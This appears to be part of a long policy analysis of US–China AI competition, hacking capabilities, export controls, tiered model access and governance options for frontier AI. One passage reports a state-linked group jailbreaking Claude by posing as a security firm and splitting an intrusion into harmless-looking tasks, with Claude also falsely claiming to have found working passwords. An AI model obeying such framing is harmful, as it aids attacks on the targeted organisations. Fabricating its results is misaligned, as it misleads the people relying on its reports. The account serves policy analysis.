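Hacking is the best test of the argument that governments need a lead, because AI can already do much of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten.

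The network had no staff defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither has shown that it could beat a well-guarded target. Many hospitals and town councils are not well guarded, though. The difference between three successes and two is probably chance. It matters more that a second company reached this level within weeks, because most defenders could do little with a few weeks' lead.

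In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which, it concluded with high confidence, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that the company's account gave too little technical detail for anyone to check.

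If the account is right, the American lead in AI did not protect the targets, because the hackers used an American model. Being ahead in building AI does not protect a country if hostile states can use its models. But Anthropic could monitor the hackers and ban them, which no developer could have done with an open-weight model.

The lead defenders need depends on how fast they can make repairs. Suppose defenders get a new model L days before attackers do. Once attackers have it, they need A days to find a flaw and build a working attack. Defenders need R days to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix everywhere, so they finish in time if L + A is at least R. If R is 60 and A is 10, they need a lead of at least 50 days. With no lead, they are exposed for 50 days.

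Once defenders have fixed a flaw, a longer lead gives them no further protection against it. The next model will find new flaws, so they need a head start each time, but it need not keep growing. They can also shorten the repair time, R, by hiring more engineers or replacing old machines, which helps against every attacker without provoking anyone.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how long repairs take. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and kept it secret to use for spying. Somebody stole the agency's hacking tool and published it. Microsoft released a fix about two months before criminals used the tool to lock computers around the world, but many organisations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The case also shows that two parts of a national edge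 can conflict, because the agency could not both use the flaw for intelligence and have Microsoft fix it.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos. Miotti recounts in Persuasion that the company withheld the model from wide release in April because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected organisations access to look for flaws in their own software. The model was finding flaws faster than people could repair them. Anthropic said at the time that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched.

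Encryption may be the hardest case. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the NSA wants "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, but even a fast upgrade would protect only future messages. A state that has already recorded its rival's traffic could still read it if someone later breaks the old encryption.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China differ partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that lead because American companies often hold back their best models for months, while some evidence suggests Chinese companies rush to release theirs.

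The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, started from computing power instead. According to ChinaTalk, it estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of around 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by distilling American models.

| Estimate | Size of the lead | What it compares | Main weakness |
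|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | American and Chinese models | One executive's judgement, and he wants tighter controls on China |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | About 7 months | Public release dates of models of similar ability | Misses models that companies keep private |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | The same, plus time that models spend inside companies | The extra 2 months are a personal estimate |
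| Institute for Progress | About 13 months, or 6.5 after distillation | Access to compute | Assumes that capability keeps following compute |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, October 2025 | About 3 months | The best open and closed models from any country | A year old, and not a comparison of countries |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Open and closed models | Also nearly a year old |

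The figures for open-weight models matter most for assessing the threat from criminals and small states, who have no frontier laboratory and use whatever models they can download. The figures for Chinese models matter more for rivalry between great powers. The two sets of figures overlap because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts the doubling time of AI's cyber capabilities at five months. Early in 2026, the UK institute had found a similar doubling time of 4.7 months on its own cyber tasks, measured by the length of task models can complete. At five months, a seven-month lead means that the leader's model can handle hacking tasks about 2.6 times as long as its rival's can. The three-year lead in Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen would make them about 150 times as long. Today's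 gap is therefore much smaller than the one he described.

The US lead over China may also be smallest in the area that matters most. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. Hacking and AI research use much the same skills.

### Defence and dominance

A defensive edge lets a state keep its ability to retaliate and fix its weaknesses before rivals can exploit them. Two rivals can both have this kind of security, with protected networks and reliable deterrents. Dominance is a lead so great that rivals can't resist whatever the leader chooses to do, so only one of them can have it.

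The case for seeking dominance became well known through *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then to do AI research itself, compressing years of progress into one year or less. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses. He therefore thought even a lead of months could be decisive. He also wanted the lead to be large, because a country in a close race would have no time for safety.

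The decisive lead Aschenbrenner describes depends on recursive self-improvement, as does the danger from exclusive access. If a laboratory with a seven-month lead began to improve its systems ten times as fast, it would make almost six years of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the point where the acceleration began. Without that acceleration, the lead would remain seven months.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. In early 2025, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the strongest models for a time, and that they might turn this lead into a lasting one.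 He wanted democracies to use such a lead well, but a Chinese official reading the essay would have seen a plan to keep China permanently behind.

Miotti replies in Persuasion that no state has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence, because the system could overpower any government's security forces. This is convincing to someone who accepts his view that nobody will control a superintelligence, but it will not persuade a government that expects to control its own. Such a government may think that only its rival's is dangerous.

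### Chips, allies and limits

Amodei now argues that democracies should hold a lead in AI but limit how they use it. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another against hostile AI. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. He accepts fully autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies, such as Ukraine's defence against Russia's invasion, but would ban their use at home. He wrote that every country would ideally join eventually.

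Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says the company concentrates on chips because democracies have a substantial lead in compute, while Chinese laboratories are not far behind in the intelligence of their models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei used his November essay to ask Washington to block shipments of these chips and tools to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and do more to protect model weights and prevent distillation.

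American policy has been less strict. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

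If all 880,000 chips had arrived, they could have done about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, assuming each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and owners used 40 per cent of that capacity. That is some 150 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, although the chips would have gone to many separate buyers.

Congress and the administration have since moved towards tighter rules, partly because of a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on overseas data centres, where Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips. Members of Congress are also trying to use the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Treasury Secretary, Scott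 Bessent, says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and is probably many years behind. If he is right that China is that far behind, controls still slow it down, but they also give it a reason to build its own chips.

Chip controls do not stop a rival from training its own models on the outputs of leading ones, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in the Chinese distillation campaigns it disclosed in February, and that a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 per cent fall in the data distillers collect. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough, because resellers offer access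 through foreign intermediaries, and anyone using a model for programming can still see the code it writes.

Stealing the weights would be even faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief would have the model but not the chips to run it at the same scale. Theft can therefore erase a lead in model quality overnight while leaving most of a lead in compute, which is one reason to want both chip controls and better security.

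A government can also use the tools it builds against foreign states on its own citizens. A tool that breaks into a foreign general's phone will also work on a local journalist's if they own the same model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for wanting to help the American government compete in AI when his own list of dangers includes armies of autonomous drones and a surveillance state that sees everything its citizens do. His proposed limits on domestic use partly answer this criticism, but they depend on the government obeying them.

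### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy that doesn't depend on being ahead. They argued that any state that saw a rival about to achieve AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

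Sabotage could begin with spying on a project, and move on to secretly spoiling a training run, openly attacking the power supply or cooling of a data centre, and finally bombing it. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. A state that knew this would have little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections.

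Critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the danger arrives, so leaders must act on intelligence about what a rival might soon be able to do. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states may be unable to observe a rival's progress well enough for this, and could either miss a real breakthrough or attack over one that did not exist. Researchers at RAND doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, which could spread out and protect its projects, and thought the attempt could start a war.

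Another problem with the proposal is that a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, and nobody has agreed on what level of compute, perplexity score or test result counts as a bid for dominance. Deterrence by sabotage is in effect a capability cap that rivals enforce by threats. Scher and colleagues would let members of their treaty use similar threats as a last resort, but would first send inspectors who could show that a suspicious building was harmless. Without inspections, a state might bomb a data centre that was training a weather model.

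Deterrence of this kind, like a compute cap, would weaken as algorithmic progress made projects smaller and easier to hide. The threat would then remain credible only against states that needed the biggest data centres.

### What racing costs

Supporters of a lead often say that it makes safety possible. The recommendations in Noahpinion include extending the American lead to allow more time to manage risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. Amodei likewise says that tighter export controls would let companies develop their models more carefully. This is reasonable, but any month the country uses for safety testing shortens its military lead by a month.

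Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial". If every American company had paused for as long, they would have used up about 12 per cent of a 12-month lead over China, or 23 per cent of a six-month lead. Since only Anthropic paused, the American lead may have hardly changed. Anthropic mainly risked falling behind its American competitors, which by Amodei's figures are only a few months apart. Much of the haste that people blame on China may come from competition between American companies, and a law that bound all of them could reduce it.

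The main dispute is over how much such a law would help China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. The estimate does not cover a pause by America alone, which most pause advocates don't want.

ChinaTalk examines stronger measures. If 16 times as much compute gives a lead of 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months. If China still regained 6.5 months through distillation, the American lead would shrink from about 6.5 months to a little over three, but the United States would remain ahead.

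Keeping finished models private for longer might reduce the American lead even less. If American laboratories delayed release by an extra six months, Chinese ones would have nothing newer to copy during that time, so the lead might stay about the same or widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. But a country that keeps its strongest models private widens the gap between its companies and its citizens.

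These estimates assume that a government with a lead would want to use it for safety. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins". According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump sees the industry as critical for global competition and an engine for the American stock market. A president who thinks like this will try to extend a longer lead, so export controls alone won't make American companies more careful.

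### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A lead can also make a rival more dangerous, because a state that expects to be helpless later has a reason to act now. Beijing has objected even to the safety proposals on these grounds. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from the global governance of AI. The reaction was predictable, since Amodei wants to slow frontier development while denying China the means to reach the frontier.

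The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule. China can respond by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts fear the new chip curbs could test an already fragile détente.

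The two governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to discuss AI's risks and benefits regularly and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

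The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before that meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

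Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering any military decision and once as covering major operations. A drone that chooses its own target in a minor skirmish would break the broader version but might comply with the narrower one. The promise extends a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

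Neither version limits how capable AI may become, and each government would struggle to check whether the other's weapons obeyed. The incident channel is more modest and probably more useful. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could have explained the mistake, but only if OpenAI had noticed the break-in and told Washington.

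## Who could hold the most capable systems

Any American edge over China belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other private companies, which train the country's strongest models and keep the weights. No American agency has disclosed a comparable model of its own. In 2026, however, the government began to influence who may use the companies' models and how soon.

### Access in tiers

Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos on 7 April (Nolan, 2026). It listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners of the programme, Project Glasswing, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join the programme.

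Anthropic held the model back because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop attackers without hindering defenders, and it knew of no other developer that had them. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools this strong. If the number is 200,000, its roughly 200 partners were one in a thousand of those organisations. It chose partners whose software many others rely on, so organisations without access also benefited, but a water company outside the programme could not use the model to check its own systems. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders' advantage would be brief.

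On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength with filters that made it refuse dangerous requests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company switched both models off for everybody that evening. An online business has no quick way to check each customer's citizenship.

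The order came in a private letter. According to ChinaTalk, officials apparently acted on a concern about a jailbreak (a way round a model's refusals) and on a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, criticised the government for taking one technology company's word over another's. It also found the legal basis shaky, because nobody has settled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after 19 days, on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

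OpenAI had meanwhile delayed a model of its own. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, restricting certain uses of the model as well as access to it. *Path to Astra* (2026) names it the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. Paying customers can use Astra, but it refuses their advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

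By late 2026 access looked roughly like this:

| Who | What they can use | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The newest models, often weeks or months before release | By working there |
| The US government | The models best at hacking, up to 30 days before other partners | The developer volunteers them |
| Trusted partners | Models or hacking functions closed to the public | The developer chooses them, sometimes with the government |
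| Paying customers | Strong models that refuse some requests | By subscription |
| Anyone with suitable hardware | Open-weight models, some months behind | By download |

### What the government gets first

The second row comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer such a model for government use before any other outsider gets it, and can then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next.

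The order rules out a compulsory licence. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the voluntary review, and calls it significant that an intelligence agency leads it. After June, a developer that skipped the review would have to worry about receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received.

A 30-day head start amounts to little more than one point on Epoch AI's index. The state gains more from having fewer restrictions. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, reports that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If so, officials were presumably testing their own networks with a model that the public could not use. Even when officials and customers use the same model, officials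 have an advantage if they may use hacking functions that the developer blocks for customers.

The White House has declined to publish the framework it drew up under the order, so only a small circle knows the detailed rules. Semafor's *View* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that they largely left out open-source developers. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the review covers only closed models and limits how the developer's own employees can use a new model until the review ends. If so, the review also works as a short waiting period of the kind Amodei wants, although officials could be using the model during that time.

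In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The order mentions conditions on how agencies may use a model they receive early, but the public cannot see them. An agency might only test the model's defences, or it might use the month to break into foreign networks or read intercepted messages. Semafor believes the real purpose of the arrangement is a head start in offensive and defensive hacking, and that this is a good reason for secrecy.

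*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a sensible compromise in which officials could publish the level of ability that triggers a review but keep the tests classified. Export rules for encryption have long stated publicly how long a key must be before controls apply, while the government has kept its methods of assessment secret. De Mooy also points out that nobody has published the criteria for becoming an approved organisation.

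Two later initiatives gave the government a larger role but little formal power over the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, following a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

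On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others, answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and must report within 120 days, by about the start of February. It will also recommend how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Justice Department has its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says prosecutors should notify the department's task force, when it asks, before they seek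 charges in cases involving AI.

Private companies now hold the most capable models, and an intelligence agency sees some of them first. People who want to change this have proposed five main arrangements.

### Several companies under common rules

OpenAI would let competing companies keep owning their models and selling access to them, but hold them all to the same capability thresholds. As a reason, it cites its own experience in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rule that bound every company would remove much of that disadvantage.

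Competition also protects the public from the holders. If one company degrades its service or spies on its customers, they can move to another. An engineer who objects to her employer's conduct can use her skills at a rival. Dean Ball, like the American Founders, compares a good balance of power to the solar system, where large and small bodies keep one another in place through their mutual pull. He opposes letting any company or oligopoly control the economy, but he doesn't want the most extreme decentralisation either.

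Dividing the most capable systems among several companies gives less protection against a government that can give orders to all of them at once. In June the Commerce Department shut down the strongest public model with one letter, and two weeks later OpenAI held back its own model. If five companies are all in one country, their government may be able to control them almost as if they were a single holder.

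Shared standards could also shield the leaders from competition, which is Le Pogam's complaint about Amodei's rules. The risk is greater if the companies with the most to lose help write the standards. OpenAI accepts that standards will have to accommodate different technical approaches and that applying them will take judgement. The people applying them could use that judgement to favour particular companies. The September accord is an early test of whether voluntary rules can work, because a company that misses a deadline loses only its reputation.

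### One national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. Aschenbrenner had predicted earlier that year that the government would eventually run such a project. The government could build its own laboratory, merge the existing companies, or leave them in private hands and direct their work through contracts and security rules.

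Supporters of centralisation want tighter security, an end to the race between American companies, and a bigger lead over China. Compute figures from the Institute for Progress give a rough estimate of the added lead, with each doubling of compute worth a little over three months. If five equal companies pooled all their chips, the project would have five times as much compute as any of them had alone, which is 2.3 doublings, or about seven and a half months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because many of the chips serve customers, and it might shrink further if a government project wasted some of its resources.

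Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the fullest comparison of one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effects on racing and security unclear. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might see a state project as a bid for dominance and speed up its own. A single project would have fewer buildings to guard and more help from the state, but foreign spies would try harder to get in, and the government could also help several companies with their security.

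Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to release strong models to win customers, which keeps the models available to the public fairly close to the companies' best. A project without rivals could keep its best systems to itself, and the gap could grow without outsiders noticing. If the state ran the project, it could also no longer act as an independent check on whoever held the systems. They tentatively concluded that centralising would be bad, and thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerged than to push for a merger.

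That conclusion seems right, although the number of projects does matter for accidents. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous lapse in a given year, and the lapses were independent, the chance of at least one lapse would be 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single, equally careful project. But a single project has nobody of equal strength to detect a lapse or help contain it, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to warn its managers. People who fear loss of control most may still prefer one project if they trust its managers to slow down, though Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" gives them little reason for that trust.

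### Control by degrees

The government could acquire most of the powers of a national project without ever announcing one. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects this to happen. His *Locked Down* (2026) describes a process that starts without legal authority. Officials tell developers they would like a say in security decisions, and the developers agree because they fear something worse and because their own products increasingly alarm them. He places the United States at this stage, and reports that officials also stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing.

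In Leicht's account, once the NSA has a new model for four weeks, officials can use delay instead of a ban. They can mention a worrying feature, take a few extra days over a test or return a call late. Each restriction starts as an overreach, and officials scale it back when people protest but keep the smaller version. If they later wanted more, they could turn to export law or the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Leicht does not think anybody is plotting this. He describes officials responding to separate problems one at a time, as when a minister acts after a call from frightened banks.

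He thinks two features of AI could make the result last. Once information about models is classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to make the decisions, and outsiders can't check the claim. Unlike a printing press, the strongest AI could also help the government keep control of the technology itself, by watching for rival developers, tracking chips and staying ahead of anyone who tries to catch up.

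This second argument depends on chips remaining scarce and easy to locate. As algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, the state would lose control of that level, though it might keep its lead because it would have more capable systems by then.

The events of 2026 mostly support Leicht. Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force to the head of the intelligence services, and the framework is still secret. But some restrictions ended. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and De Mooy puts the restricted phase of GPT-5.6 at two weeks. Leicht also expected officials to pressure open-source AI, but the leaked description of the framework exempts it. A year with three interventions is too short to show whether they form a ratchet.

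Leicht considers the dangers real and does not want the government to ignore them, although he would accept a good deal more misuse in return for wider access. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved and Congress to pass even a minimal law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. He also wants independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models, so that intelligence agencies can no longer claim to be the only experts. Two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and he doubts that an intelligence agency would have done it as well.

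### A project shared by several states

Several governments could build the strongest systems together, so that no single government held them. The strictest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development, though companies could still build narrow systems, and would share the benefits among themselves.

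If MAGIC worked, it would end the race, and each member would have a reason to stop the others from misusing the systems. But it would need the same worldwide enforcement as a complete ban, because the states would have to find and stop every other project. It would also put the most capable systems in one laboratory, which the host government could send soldiers to seize. Members could reduce this danger by splitting the weights and the chips between countries so that nobody could run the system alone, though this would be somewhat slower. Nothing would stop the members from jointly dominating everyone else.

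Other proposals borrow from CERN, the European physics laboratory, which 12 countries founded in 1954. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", mainly so that scientists outside the big companies have enough compute. Such a laboratory would be useful for safety research, but it is a poor model for holding dangerous systems, since a publication rule would make their methods available to everyone, including hostile states.

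Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, is a better precedent for sharing a valuable technology in which one country leads. The United States and ten other countries set it up in 1964. The American share was about 61 per cent, enough to block any decision, but important decisions also needed some support from other members. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The United States accepted a smaller share as the network grew, and gained partners that might otherwise have built their own networks.

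The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and set up a rival called Intersputnik in 1971. If Western countries formed a consortium for AI, China would probably stay out and set up its own, which would leave the most dangerous race in place. Rival countries can build things together, as China, Russia and the United States are doing at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. But ITER's members planned in 2006 to switch it on about ten years later, and in 2024 they postponed the start of research until 2034. A similar delay would suit people who want AI to slow down, if no government were building the same systems faster on its own.

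Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis gives states a reason to cooperate, thinks there may be no time to set up an organisation of this kind. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that one or more companies develop the technology under government-defined rules, and that people, funds and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The companies would strengthen their internal governance, and the host government would promise not to seize foreign investors' property. Bostrom admits the model is imperfect, but if powerful AI is coming soon, he prefers it to AI versions of the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat because it builds on existing companies and laws.

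A foreign state would lose less from a company winning the AI race if it owned part of that company, and so would have less reason to sabotage it. But shares provide income more reliably than control. A country of 50 million people would have to spend $10 billion, or $200 per person, to buy 1 per cent of a $1 trillion company, and would get only 1 per cent of the votes. Poor countries could not afford even that. The American government already reviews foreign investment for threats to national security, and would be unlikely to let the Chinese state buy a large stake. A promise not to seize the company is also least reliable in the kind of emergency that foreign shareholders would worry about most.

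### Wide access

Some people think it is safest for everybody to hold the most capable systems. If anyone can download the strongest models, no company can cut off its critics' access and no government has a system that its citizens lack. Citizens could, for example, use their own AI to check what the government's AI recommends. Ball wants individuals to have broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom, and control over nearly all aspects of them, even if that means somewhat less security. But he makes an exception for a small class of serious risks that call for collective action.

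Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers the objection that wide access would arm criminals. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he calls "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Against engineered viruses, these technologies include better air filtering, ultraviolet light that disinfects rooms, and faster vaccines. In computing, they include software that can be mathematically proven correct. He argues that a society that is easy to defend doesn't need a powerful central authority to keep it safe.

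He reported a series of polls of his Twitter followers, in which most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. His followers are not typical, since many of them work on technology designed to avoid central control, but the polls do show that people can support both decentralisation and slowing AI down.

The difficulty with d/acc is that defences take longer to put in place than models take to release. A developer can publish a model in an afternoon, but fitting air filters in every school takes years. Even a free software fix can go uninstalled for months, as WannaCry showed. Until the defences are in place, each release helps whoever acts first. Safeguards like the filters on Fable 5 don't protect an open model, because anyone who holds the weights can train them away. Leicht suggests that supporters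 of open models should fund research into removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that users can't easily restore them.

Publishing weights also does less to make people equal than it seems to. A government with 100,000 chips and a student with one might use identical models, but the government could run 100,000 times as many copies.

Besides defence, Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposes legal liability for harm and, if that proves too weak, an emergency brake. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so the signers could not stop the public's machines and keep an army's running. This would solve the problem of state exemptions better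 than most plans for a cap. However, it would not cover chips that states had already bought or might secretly build without the signature requirement, and every great power would have to trust the three bodies.

### No holder

The remaining option is for nobody to build the most dangerous systems. Miotti once wanted MAGIC to be the only exception to a worldwide ban, but his June 2026 essay asks for a prohibition and does not mention a joint laboratory. He points to the unusually broad coalition that backed a call for a prohibition on superintelligence in autumn 2025. It included Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Barack Obama; Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. OpenAI has promised that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and it wants every frontier laboratory to promise the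 same.

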